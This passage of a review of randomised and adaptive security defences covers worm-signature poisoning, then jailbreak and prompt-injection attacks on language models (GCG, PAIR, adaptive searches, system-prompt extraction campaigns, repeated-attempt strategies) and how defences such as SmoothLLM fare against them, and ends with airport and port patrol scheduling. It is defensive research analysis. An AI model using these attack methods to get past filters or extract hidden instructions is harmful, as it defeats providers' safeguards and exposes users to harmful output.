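- **Reversible responses.** A lock that expires after half an hour is a small nuisance to someone who mistyped a password, but an attacker can set it off again as soon as it expires.
- **Rate limits.** If the program may lock at most 20 accounts an hour, nobody can use it to shut out 5,000 employees at once. An attacker can, however, use up the allowance with 20 false alarms and then begin the real attack. When the program reaches its limit, it should therefore switch to a milder response, such as the phone code, and not stop responding altogether.
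- **Random responses.** A program that responds to half of all alarms, chosen at random, halves the damage from false alarms but also lets through half of the real attacks that it would have stopped. Randomising the form or delay of the response is more useful, because it helps to hide what set the response off and the program still acts on every alarm.

A response can also go wrong without an attacker's involvement. In a guide to the difficulties of applying its resiliency techniques, MITRE recommends testing each planned response thoroughly before relying on it and planning how to return to a known good state if a change fails halfway through.

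### Filters that block the wrong traffic

A false alarm can do more damage if the defender's software uses it to write a new rule. Programs called signature generators collect suspicious network traffic, look for strings of bytes that recur in it, and write a rule, or signature, that blocks any traffic containing those strings. Engineers developed them because a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can spread faster than people can write rules.

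Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed that attackers can make a company's filter block its own staff or customers. In an allergy attack, the attacker sends suspicious-looking traffic that leads the company's automatic signature generator to write a signature matching ordinary traffic, which the filter then blocks.

One precaution is to test each new signature on a stored sample of normal traffic and discard it if it would block too much. In *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007), Chung and Mok devised two attacks that get past this test. They found that the attacks, when used against the signature generators Polygraph and Hamsa, would block 10 to 100 per cent of web requests to CNN, Amazon and Google.

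Storing a larger sample might not help, since Chung and Mok argue that the test fails whenever normal traffic has certain common characteristics. The company could instead slow traffic that matches a new signature, and block it only after a person has checked the signature. Mistakes would then be easier to reverse, but a fast worm would have more time to spread.

An attacker may also want the opposite result, a signature that fails to block the worm. Researchers built Polygraph to stop worms that change their appearance with each copy. Such a worm can vary everything except a few bytes that it needs to exploit a flaw in the target's software, and Polygraph looks for those bytes. It can generate three kinds of signature. One requires a set of strings, another requires the strings in a fixed order, and the third gives each string a score and blocks traffic whose total is too high.

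Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, simulated a worm that sends decoys along with each copy of itself. A decoy shares some random strings with its copy but lacks the bytes that matter. Polygraph tends to group each copy with its decoy, because they have more in common than two copies of the worm do, and so it picks out the wrong strings. This is how often Polygraph failed to produce a useful signature, in two sets of 45 and 20 runs:

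| Kind of signature | One decoy per copy | Two decoys per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Set of strings | 65–73% | 89–95% |
| Strings in a fixed order | 40–60% | 73–90% |
| Scores | 90–100% | 100% |
| All three at once | 20–44% | 62–85% |

Polygraph's designers reported that it still worked when 80 per cent of the traffic it learned from was harmless. With one decoy per copy of the worm, that share is only 50 per cent. A detector's tolerance for accidental errors is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles deliberate ones. In one test of the scoring method, the company would have had to either block nearly 12 per cent of harmless requests or miss every copy of the worm.

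Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version of Polygraph because the original was not public. Each of these runs used only five copies of the worm. The researchers suggest filtering out the decoys by comparing reports from several sensors, on individual machines as well as on the network. A sensor on a machine can check whether a message takes control of a program, which a decoy never does.

Such checks don't defeat every attack of this kind. Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph*, showed that a worm can mislead the learner even if every sample is genuine. Their worm has a stock of α irrelevant strings, and includes each one in a given copy with probability p. After the learner has seen s copies, about αpˢ of these strings will have appeared in all of them by chance. The learner treats those strings as essential, so its signature misses any later copy that lacks one of them. The share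 of copies it misses is

1 − p^(αpˢ).

With 400 strings and a probability of 0.995, the signature misses about 85 per cent of new copies after ten samples, 70 per cent after a hundred and 15 per cent after five hundred. The learner eventually produces a correct signature, but the worm keeps spreading in the meantime. Newsome and colleagues calculate that attacks of this type could let a worm infect 33 per cent of vulnerable machines, when Polygraph could otherwise have stopped it at 0.5 per cent.

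Using a better learner of the same kind can't fully solve the problem. *Limits of Learning-based Signature* derives lower bounds on how long any algorithm that extracts patterns in this way takes to find the right signature when an adversary is trying to mislead it.

Newsome and colleagues therefore recommend analysing what each part of a sample does, or learning from malicious samples that the attacker did not create. The first approach has a sound basis because the flaw in the software determines which bytes the worm needs. The worm's author can't remove those bytes, however many irrelevant strings he adds.

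The same problem arises when an AI model reads the alerts and chooses the response. Ross and colleagues include AI-supported automated decisions among their examples of adaptive response, for when no human operator is available. The model has to read logs, and attackers write part of what is in them. For example, if the file server records the user name in every failed log-in, an attacker can enter a false clue or an instruction to the model as the user name. The company's software should therefore confirm the facts from a source the attacker can't write to before it carries out a drastic decision. Limits on the number of changes and an easy way to undo them are useful here too.

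### Confusion from random changes

Bodeau and Graubart warn that badly designed random changes leave users and administrators unsure how the system will behave. If the file server moves while someone is saving a document, the user may repeat a command that should run only once. An administrator may dismiss an intruder's activity as a random change, or investigate a random change as a suspected intrusion. Bodeau and Graubart suggest counting these errors but give no counts of their own.

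Attackers can exploit this confusion. Suppose the company follows one of the NIST guide's examples and asks its staff to log in again at random intervals. Staff will get used to unexpected password requests, so an attacker's fake log-in page is less likely to make them suspicious. A physical security key that works only with the genuine page would largely remove this risk.

Bodeau and Graubart want such changes to be "user-transparent", meaning that legitimate users and administrators should not notice their effects. For the file server, that might involve giving the staff's programs the new address before closing the old one.

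Random changes can also interfere with checks that software is behaving normally. Suppose a company's file server always answers a request in 90 to 110 milliseconds, and malicious software on it would add 50. Any answer that takes longer than 110 milliseconds is then a sign of infection. But suppose the company adds a random delay of up to 200 milliseconds to each answer, so that attackers can't tell from the timing whether anyone has noticed them. Normal answers then take 90 to 310 milliseconds, and only about one in five answers from an infected server takes longer than that. The company could still detect the infection by averaging many answers, but that takes more time.

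Random changes can also produce false alarms. When the server moves, programs that keep trying the old address may look like an attacker scanning the network. Staff might decide to ignore all alarms for five minutes after each change. With one change an hour, they would ignore alarms 8 per cent of the time, and an attacker who can see the changes could act in those minutes. If the company switches to one change a minute after a warning, staff who follow this rule will ignore every alarm when an attack is most likely.

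Ross and colleagues' chart of how techniques interact also marks a possible conflict between unpredictability and coordinated protection, which means making separate defences work together. For example, if the file server moves at an unpredictable time, a firewall that still allows connections only to the old address will block staff from reaching it. The firewall team could allow connections to every address the server might use, but this would weaken the network's protection. The chart does not show how often such conflicts occur or how serious they are.

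Deleting a service can also destroy evidence that investigators or a court may need, as MITRE points out. A random rebuild that removes an undetected intruder may also remove the only traces of how he got in, so he can use the same route again. The company can save a copy of the server's disk and memory before each rebuild, but frequent rebuilds would then require a lot of storage.

According to MITRE's guide, defenders need a way to tell whether an unexpected event comes from the system's own unpredictability or from an attacker. Bodeau and Graubart likewise ask engineers how risk-adaptive changes will show up in the defender's situational awareness. One solution is a log, readable by the monitoring software, that records the time, the machine, and the old and new settings for each random change. The software then sets aside an alarm only if a logged change fully explains it, so staff no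 longer need to ignore every alarm for five minutes. If the log shows that the server moved to a new address at 3.12, staff can disregard an alarm about that address, but not one about a second unknown machine that appears a minute later.

A log can also restore the timing check. If the server records the random delay it adds to each answer, the monitoring software can subtract that delay. This leaves the 90 to 110 milliseconds that a healthy server takes, so an extra 50 milliseconds stands out as clearly as before.

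The log then becomes a target too, because an attacker can learn where the server is now from the latest entry. If he can also add entries, he can make an intrusion look like a planned change. The company should therefore let only its monitoring staff and software read the log, and only the software that makes the changes write to it.

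## Attack tests on AI models

Attackers can mislead any language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, through the text it receives. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users sometimes find wording that makes a model comply anyway, which researchers call a jailbreak. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email that the model will read while working for somebody else. Researchers can run thousands of attacks on a model and revise each one based on the last one's results, so they can test how defences that change at random, or in response to observed threats, perform against attackers who adapt.

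### Random changes to the prompt

One early jailbreak, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses a computer search to find a string of characters, usually gibberish, that makes a model comply when it follows a harmful request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that these strings are fragile. Changing a tenth of the characters was often enough to stop them from working. Their defence, also called SmoothLLM, exploits this in four steps:

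1. It makes several copies of the user's prompt, usually fewer than twenty.
2. It alters a small share of the characters in each copy at random.
3. It sends every copy to the model and checks whether each answer is a refusal.
4. It takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers from the winning side.

SmoothLLM randomly alters copies of every prompt, whether or not it looks suspicious, so its changes are random rather than triggered. Without this defence, the GCG attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time against Vicuna and 51 per cent of the time against Llama 2, two small models whose inner workings are public. With more than six copies, both rates fell below 1 per cent. So did the rates for five commercial models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, when the researchers attacked them with strings found using Vicuna.

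Robey and colleagues argued that the attacker does most of the computation, because GCG needs about 256,000 queries to find one string. But the attacker runs that search only once per string, whereas the defender has to process extra copies of every prompt that anyone sends. Other attacks are also far cheaper. PAIR, for instance, uses a second language model to reword a request until the target model complies. Robey (2024) reports in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that PAIR takes about 34 seconds and three US cents to find a successful prompt.

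PAIR's prompts are also ordinary sentences, which usually still make sense with a few misspellings, so they don't depend on exact characters the way GCG's strings do. A later version of *SmoothLLM* claims only "improved robustness" against GCG, PAIR and other attacks.

### What the guarantees assume

Robey and colleagues also proved a guarantee, but only for attacks that are "k-unstable". Such an attack fails whenever at least k characters of its added string change, and works whenever fewer do. From k, the length of the prompt and the share of characters altered, they calculate α, the probability that a single altered copy defeats the attack. With N copies, the vote then protects the model with probability

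Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 to t = N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. Voting magnifies whichever side's advantage is already there. With ten copies, an attack that works on 20 per cent of altered copies wins the vote only 0.6 per cent of the time. One that works on 70 per cent of them wins 85 per cent of the time.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption that an attack always fails once k characters have changed. They found that it rarely holds on Llama 2 and Vicuna. As more characters changed, the attacks' success rate declined gradually and never reached zero. Two of their fitted curves level off at 1.3 and 4.3 per cent. They therefore assume only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed, and they estimate ε from tests.

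In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants to stop at least 95 per cent of GCG-style attacks on Llama 2. It sets k at 6 and ε at 5 per cent, and they recommend ten copies. By their formula, each copy defeats the attack about 93 per cent of the time, so even two copies would stop more than 99 per cent of attacks.

The formula gives such a good result because it treats the copies as independent. But the 5 per cent is an average over many attack strings, and the fitted average would be the same whether every string survives 5 per cent of the time or one string in twenty always survives and the rest never do. Voting removes nearly all of the risk in the first case but none in the second, because all the copies of a surviving string succeed together. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the effects of the changes may not be independent. They also assume that the attacker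 doesn't adapt to the random changes.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, prove a more general result. Any defence that votes over N randomly altered copies succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

For 95 per cent protection with ten copies, the paper's bound requires an α of at least 0.89. The paper calls this bound tight, but by the exact formula an α of 0.70 is enough. The defender has to know α, and she can measure it only on attacks she already has. A new kind of attack has a new α, so the guarantee doesn't extend to unknown threats.

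### Attackers who know the defence

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against an attacker who knew about it. SmoothLLM's random changes block a calculation that GCG relies on, so the researchers ran GCG against a simplified stand-in for the defence. The resulting strings were no stronger than those made for an undefended model. This is evidence that GCG is hard to adapt, but an attacker could use another method.

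Lin and colleagues ran PAIR directly against each defended model, so that it could learn from the defended model's answers. (Robey's thesis describes runs of PAIR with 30 parallel conversations of three rounds each, or up to 90 attempts per request.) They compared SmoothLLM with their own method, DR-Smoothing, which alters each copy at random and then repairs it, for instance by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it. They also tested erase-and-check, which involves no chance. It systematically deletes parts of the prompt and checks what is left. These are PAIR's success rates, with the share of instructions that Qwen2.5 followed correctly in a separate test on harmless requests:

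| Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 | Harmless instructions followed (Qwen2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 12% | 32% | 56% | 62% |
| SmoothLLM | 60% | 8% | 28% | 40% | 31% |
| DR-Smoothing | 22% | 2% | 12% | 16% | 58% |
| Erase-and-check | 12% | 2% | 6% | 10% | 34% |

SmoothLLM stopped few of the attacks on Qwen2.5 and halved its usefulness. Robey and colleagues had found no significant loss on question-answering tests when they altered about 5 per cent of the characters. Lin and colleagues' test was probably more sensitive to small changes, because it included tasks such as writing a letter entirely in lower case.

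DR-Smoothing kept most of the models' usefulness and stopped more attacks. Erase-and-check, which uses no randomness, stopped at least as many attacks as DR-Smoothing on every model, but it failed on many more harmless requests. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that unpredictability stopped PAIR. All four models are also old and, apart from GPT-3.5, small.

PAIR is a general-purpose attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead chose and tuned an attack for each of twelve published defences, using plenty of computing power. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes prompts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the scores to propose better prompts. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates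 near zero.

Two of the defences tell the model more clearly which text to obey. Fixed attacks from a standard test set succeeded against these as little as 1 per cent of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2 per cent with the fixed attacks to 96 per cent with the adaptive search. Three of four separate filters that look for attacks let through more than 90 per cent of them, and the fourth let through 71 per cent.

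None of the twelve was a smoothing defence, so these figures don't measure how SmoothLLM or DR-Smoothing would do against an attack of this strength. The closest were two defences that depend on the attacker not knowing something. One of them, MELON, runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again, which suggests that they came from planted text and not from the user. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time, because the search happened to find prompts that took effect only in the first run. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence succeeded 95 per cent of the time, so secrecy stopped about one in five of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

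These rates are for an attacker who could keep trying without penalty. In the tests against filters, the attacker also received a confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial service could withhold. The results are good evidence that a determined attacker will eventually get past such defences, but they don't show how likely any single attempt is to succeed.

### Defences that held for 250 attempts

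Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, recorded how long different defences lasted. They hid three secrets in the instructions that a developer gives a model, and had a second model try to extract them. It made ten attempts per round and used the results to plan the next round. Both sides used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off. After 25 rounds, or 250 attempts, the defences had begun to leak but none had given up everything. This is how many attempts each had withstood by the end of the round in which a severe leak occurred:

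| Defence | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Screening incoming prompts | 390 |
| Telling the model never to reveal secrets | 490 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 840 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 2,470 |
| Repeating the security rules at the end of the prompt | 2,770 |

Each figure comes from a single campaign, so luck may explain part of the ranking. The leaks came suddenly, when one attempt succeeded after hundreds had achieved almost nothing. A short test would therefore have rated all five defences too highly.

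Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but their results include an exception. When they combined several such defences, only 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked anything, and the worst leak was too small to contain a secret.

The only defence that never leaked when used alone was a fixed rule in ordinary software, which blocked any answer containing text from the secret instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attempts, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would make 30,000. They also measured leaks by searching answers for the same text. An answer that disguised a secret, for instance by spelling it backwards, could have passed the rule without counting as a leak, so the result is little evidence that the rule stops disguised leaks. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and they recommend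 its product in the paper.

A fixed rule offers a stronger guarantee if it controls what the model can do instead of what it writes. In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) puts a small program between the model and the outside world. The program labels each piece of text by its source, and nothing in the text can raise its label. It permits an action only if the sources that control the action are trusted enough. Shkolnikov proves that untrusted text cannot authorise an action, provided the labels are right and nobody has tampered with the program or the software that carries out its decisions. The proof holds whatever the model does, so it covers unknown attacks on the model.

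The proof doesn't cover what the model writes. To protect that, Shkolnikov has the model remove commands from less trusted text before using it. On Gemma 4, this raised the share of attacks defeated from 27 to 94 per cent and lowered quality by about 4 per cent. Against an attacker who adapted, the share fell to 87 per cent, so attacks got through about twice as often. The boundary on actions also doesn't stop a user who wants dangerous instructions, because that user is after the text itself.

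### Repeated attempts

Suppose an attack works 2 per cent of the time. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 10 per cent for five tries and 87 per cent for a hundred. The organisation that aimed to stop 95 per cent of attacks has the same problem. If each submission has a 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who submits his prompt ten times has a 40 per cent chance of success.

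Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who ask for something until their parents give in. They studied image classifiers, not language models. In one defence, randomised smoothing, the program adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each one and takes a vote, much as SmoothLLM does with text. They compared it with a version that used the same noise every time. Resubmitting an image to the fixed version achieved nothing, because it always gave the same answer, but each try against the random version improved the attacker's chances, even when the program took its vote from a hundred copies.

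They also tested whether the fixed versions were easier to attack in the first place. For randomised smoothing, the two versions were about equally hard to fool once the vote included five or more copies, so the protection came from the voting rather than the randomness. A second defence also did about as well with fixed noise as with random noise. But a third, DiffPure, classified 88 per cent of attacked images correctly with random noise and only 67 per cent with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83 per cent, and cycling through three did as well as random noise.

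This comparison leaves out a drawback of fixed noise, because the attacker in the Nag Factor test always resubmits the same image. If he changes the image slightly, the fixed defence may give a different answer, so he gets another try. Fixing the noise therefore helps only to the extent that useful variations are hard to find.

Randomness also makes a defence harder to evaluate. If a defence fails against an attack one time in fifty, a tester who tries that attack once has a 98% chance of missing the failure. Randomness can also disrupt the step-by-step search behind many attacks, which makes the defence look strong until somebody designs a search that averages over the noise. A tester can search a fixed defence systematically for inputs that fool it, because she gets the same result each time she checks an input.

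Language models pose this problem even without a random defence, because they normally choose their words partly at random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers sent the same harmful requests repeatedly. Every request eventually succeeded according to a check that looked only for phrases of refusal. The success rate was 50 per cent when another language model judged the answers, and 42 per cent when the researchers read them informally. Some of the extra successes may have been nonsense that contained no refusal. Robey and colleagues had noticed a similar error. When they altered too many characters, the model replied that the question made no sense, and their check counted this as a successful attack.

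### Are the tries independent?

The calculation that gives 87 per cent assumes that every request has the same 2 per cent chance on every try. But an average of 2 per cent can arise in other ways:

| Where the 2 per cent comes from | Success within 5 tries | Success within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every request works 2% of the time | 10% | 87% |
| One request in ten works 20% of the time, the rest never | 7% | 10% |
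| One request in fifty always works, the rest never | 2% | 2% |

The first row is the worst case for a given average, because any variation between requests sends some of the extra tries to requests that would never work. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studies an attack that sends many randomly altered versions of one request, and describes how the chance of success on a single try varies from request to request. The attack's success over many tries therefore doesn't follow the simple formula, and a defender can't calculate the risk of a thousand tries from the average success rate of a single try.

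The table assumes the attacker keeps repeating the same request. If any harmful answer will do, he can send a hundred different requests instead, and his chance of at least one success is about 87 per cent in all three rows. However, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a new version of a prompt counts as a new try only if it changes something the filter responds to. If the service first corrects odd spelling and capitals, a hundred versions that differ only in those ways count as a single try. In the paper's tests, a search that varied its prompts more deeply reached 3.8 times as many kinds of harmful answer, even though it faced a filter five times as strict on each try.

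The same point applies to SmoothLLM's votes. Using more copies protects the model better, partly because the result of the vote is less random. With ten copies, an attack that works on 30 per cent of altered copies wins the vote about 5 per cent of the time, so a persistent attacker will soon get through. With a hundred copies, the same attack wins fewer than one vote in ten thousand.

### Limiting the number of attempts

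A provider can also limit how often an attacker may try. Suppose a service closes an account as soon as its alarm goes off. The attacker succeeds with probability p on each try, and a failed try sets off the alarm with probability s. His chance of succeeding before he loses the account is

p / (p + (1 − p)s).

Even an alarm that misses four failed tries in five helps a great deal. If p is 2 per cent, it reduces the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding from certainty to 9 per cent. A response that stops repeated tries therefore restores much of the value of a random defence, which in turn gives the alarm time to work. SmoothLLM could supply the alarm, because its copies of a prompt are likely to give different results when the prompt is close to working. As Robey and colleagues describe it, however, the defence only returns a refusal and lets the user try again.

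Closing accounts this readily would be unfair to innocent users, since most alarms are false when attacks are rare. Suppose the alarm goes off for one harmless request in a thousand, and a typical customer sends a hundred requests a month. Within a year, the service would wrongly close about 70 per cent of its customers' accounts. If it waited for three alarms in one month, it would wrongly close about 0.2 per cent, but the attacker's chance of success would rise from 9 to 25 per cent. The service could respond to the first two alarms more mildly, such as by applying a stricter filter to that account for the rest of the month.

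As with the password lockout, an attacker who knows this rule could stay under the limit by stopping after two alarms each month, unless the service hides the alarms from him. The same people also tend to set off false alarms repeatedly. A chemist or a security researcher might set off three in a morning, and the 0.2 per cent figure doesn't account for this. The service could give such users a higher limit after checking who they are and where they work.

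Identity checks also matter because closing an account does little to stop someone who can open another. Under the rule that closes an account at the first alarm, an attacker with twenty accounts has an 86 per cent chance of success. Asking for a payment card or an official document makes each new account more expensive, though stolen cards and documents weaken the check. Account limits don't apply to a model that anyone can download, and attackers can rehearse on one before trying a commercial service. Robey and colleagues tested commercial models this way, using strings prepared on Vicuna.

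### Updating a filter after an attack

The filters in these examples stay the same, and a fixed filter can do badly against attacks that are new to it. In a test described in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), the widely used filter LlamaGuard missed 28 per cent of plainly worded harmful requests, but 50, 80 and 88 per cent of the same kind of request in three disguises absent from its training.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes accepting that some new jailbreaks will work and updating the filter quickly after the first few. When the provider discovers a jailbreak, a language model writes up to a thousand variations on it, each with a different harmful aim. The provider then trains the filter on these variations and on harmless requests.

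The tests used six kinds of jailbreak on GPT-4o and two smaller models. After the filter was trained on one example of each kind, the success rate of further attacks of the same kind fell by 99.6 per cent on average. For altered versions, such as a request in Morse code when the filter had been trained only on other codes, it fell by 93.6 per cent. Over both sets of attacks, the average success rate was 12 per cent after training on the original examples alone and about 1.3 per cent with a thousand variations of each.

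Peng and colleagues compared this with simpler updates. In one, a language model wrote text patterns for the service to block. These patterns worked well against further attacks of the same kind but much less well against altered ones, as one might expect of rules that match particular words.

The altered attacks were new versions of the six kinds of jailbreak that the filter had already seen, so the experiment doesn't show how the filter would handle a kind that resembles none of them. The test attacks also came from fixed sets, so no attacker could study the updated filter and look for its gaps. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the updates work might design attacks around them. Repeated attempts could also get through. If an altered attack originally worked half the time, a reduction of 93.6 per cent would leave it working 3.2 per cent of the time, and at least one of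 a hundred independent tries would succeed with probability 96 per cent.

To measure wrongful refusals, Peng and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. All the methods refused more harmless requests than before, but the retrained filter refused only slightly more. This result probably understates how often the filter wrongly refuses requests, because the researchers had also used WildChat requests to train it and set its threshold. They acknowledge that this may have made it better suited to WildChat in particular. The collection also leaves out conversations that other filters had marked as inappropriate, so it may contain few of the harmless requests that are easiest to mistake for harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

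### The delay before an update

The experiment counts how many examples the filter needs but doesn't measure how long the update takes. The total delay includes both the time until the provider notices the attack and the time the update takes, and which matters more depends on how common the attack is. Suppose people use a new jailbreak successfully 200 times a day, the provider notices 1 per cent of successful uses, and an update takes three days. On average, about 100 uses occur before the provider notices one, and another 600 before the update is ready. Cutting the update to one day would prevent 400 uses, while doubling the share that the provider notices would prevent only about 50.

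Suppose instead that a group keeps the jailbreak secret and uses it twice a day. The provider again notices after about 100 uses, which now takes 50 days, and only six more uses occur during the update. A faster update would prevent four uses, while doubling the share of uses the provider notices would still prevent 50. Rapid response is therefore much better suited to jailbreaks that spread publicly than to those that a few people keep secret. Peng and colleagues recommend paying outsiders to report jailbreaks, but this would help with secret ones only if somebody honest also discovered them.

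*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, updates the filter in a working service when it discovers either a new jailbreak technique or a kind of harmful content that the filter doesn't cover. Its defensive team finds new techniques through customers' reports, its own test attacks, research papers and security forums, because the company considers automatic detection unreliable. The team writes a description of each technique and collects at least 30 examples. One AI agent then generates training data from them, and another checks the data.

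When a new kind of content appears, software groups similar requests and the team decides whether each group represents a real danger, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise. This takes longer than a fully automatic update, but makes it harder for attackers to corrupt the filter with misleading examples. The team also reads forums and papers, so it can respond to some techniques before anyone uses them against a customer.

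Peng and colleagues point out that even a fast update comes too late if a single harmful answer could do great damage. They assume that the provider can recognise such answers only after sending them, for instance because the service displays each word as the model produces it. A provider willing to make users wait could check each answer before sending it.

*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that changes in response to observed threats. A classifier first sorts requests into safe and unsafe. Safe requests go straight to the main model. For an unsafe request, a guard model writes a new prompt containing a summary of the request, its dangers and instructions for the main model's response. Another model then scores the answer. If the score is too low, the guard model uses the failure to revise its prompt and tries again before the user sees anything. The guard model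 can also be trained later on collected successes and failures.

EvoDefense cut the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that builds its own library of strategies, from 29.4 to 8.4 per cent on Gemini 3 Flash. The guard model had trained on examples of this attack, but it also did well against three attacks it had not trained on. On Vicuna and Mistral, success rates of up to 72.5 per cent fell below 9.5 per cent.

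In the main comparison, however, Li and colleagues allowed only one round of defence per request to save time, so those results don't test the repeated revisions. They also tested the defence by replaying attacks that had worked on undefended models. If an attacker can get the first classifier to classify a harmful request as safe, the request goes straight to the model without any of the later checks.

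## Trials with human adversaries

Most of the attackers so far have been equations or computer programs. Those in the patrolling games are assumed to know the defender's odds and always pick the best target. Real attackers may misjudge the odds or give up early, so a defence designed for a perfect opponent may not be the best against them. Since 2007, police and the US Coast Guard have used randomised schedules computed from models of this kind, and psychologists have paid volunteers to play similar games.

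### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport don't have enough officers to check cars on every road into the airport. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that before August 2007 the police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and chose its road from a fixed sequence that eventually repeated. They then began using ARMOR, a program from the University of Southern California that chooses roads and times partly by chance. Three months later they also used it to assign dog patrols to the airport's eight terminals.

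*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the program's inputs. The police enter the number of checkpoints they can staff, the traffic on each road at each hour, and how much damage an attacker could do by using that road. Heavy traffic lowers the chance that a checkpoint will catch him. The police also list several types of attacker and the probability of each, such as 20 per cent for a well-financed terrorist and 80 per cent for an amateur.

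ARMOR then solves a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a policy and the other sees it before replying. The police commit to a probability xᵢ for each combination i of roads. An attacker of type l knows these probabilities and picks the road j(l) that suits him best, or stays at home. The program looks for the probabilities that maximise

Σ pₗ Σ xᵢ Rₗ(i, j(l)), summed over the types l and the combinations i,

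where pₗ is the probability of facing type l, and Rₗ is what the police gain or lose when they cover combination i and he attacks by road j(l).

Suppose there are three roads, A, B and C, and enough officers for two checkpoints. A and B lead to valuable targets and C doesn't. For each time slot, the program draws one of the three possible pairs of roads at random. In Pita and colleagues' illustration, it might choose A and B 70 per cent of the time, A and C 15 per cent, and B and C 15 per cent. A and B would then each have a checkpoint 85 per cent of the time, and C 30 per cent.

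Officers can overrule the draw, for example if they have a tip about a particular road, so on paper ARMOR is a combined policy. In the example, forbidding C would leave A and B as the only possible draw, making the schedule completely predictable. The program therefore warns officers when they force an unlikely choice or forbid a likely one. Taylor and colleagues report that the police had not changed the schedules in practice, so the airport was in effect making only random changes.

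### What the airport's record can measure

The new schedule was harder to predict than a repeating sequence. Pita and colleagues also report, as percentages, how often each of five checkpoints was used during the same shift in two different weeks. The percentages fit 21 placements a week, divided 7, 1, 7, 0 and 6 in the first week and 4, 5, 5, 3 and 4 in the second. An observer relying on the first week would have expected no officers on road 4, but would have met them there three times in the second.

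It is much harder to say whether ARMOR stopped any attacks. Its designers calculated that three dog teams following its schedule would protect the terminals better than six teams sent to terminals with equal probability. For one Friday, the police's expected score was 1.37 with three teams using ARMOR and −1.47 with six teams using equal odds. But both calculations assume the same payoffs and perfectly rational attacker that ARMOR used to choose its odds. With the same number of teams, ARMOR therefore could not have scored lower than equal odds, regardless of how real attackers behave.

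Taylor and colleagues tested that assumption about attackers in a laboratory game. Participants tried to steal gold from pirates, who stood in for the airport police, and earned more if they chose their target well. Some could see exactly how often the pirates guarded each target, some knew nothing about it, and the rest had partial information. The researchers report that in every version of the game, ARMOR's odds protected the gold better than equal odds did. This is good evidence for weighting the odds by the value of the targets, but not for choosing at random, because both policies were random.

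The evidence from the airport itself is mainly arrests. In January 2009, officers at ARMOR's checkpoints found firearms in seven cars. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging, but it doesn't support their inference that the police were catching potential attackers "at a high rate". They give no figure for any month before ARMOR, and the police had more checkpoints by January 2009 because their budget had grown. Nobody knows how many guns got through. Three of the seven stops also ended without an arrest, so the police presumably did not think those drivers were about to attack the airport.

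*Viterbi-CREATE Anti-Terror Program to Protect Airports Passes 6-month Review*, a university news article (Gribben, 2008), reported that an analysis of ARMOR's six-month trial "shows that it works". Pita and colleagues, who designed ARMOR, were more careful. They quote a police chief's testimony that the airport had become safer, but note that this was not a controlled experiment and that ARMOR may not have been the cause.

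### Patrol boats in Boston

The Coast Guard has used a related program, PROTECT, in the Port of Boston since April 2011. It decides when each patrol starts, which parts of the port the boat visits and what the crew does there. An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013), in *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*, explain that it drops the assumption of a perfect attacker. Instead, the attacker usually picks better targets but sometimes makes mistakes. If target i is worth Gᵢ to him, allowing for the chance of meeting a patrol, he picks it with probability

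e^(λGᵢ) / Σ e^(λGⱼ), summed over all targets j.

λ measures how reliably an adversary picks the target worth more to him. If one target is worth 2 to him and another is worth 1, he picks the better one 50 per cent of the time when λ is 0, 82 per cent when it is 1.5, and 98 per cent when it is 4.

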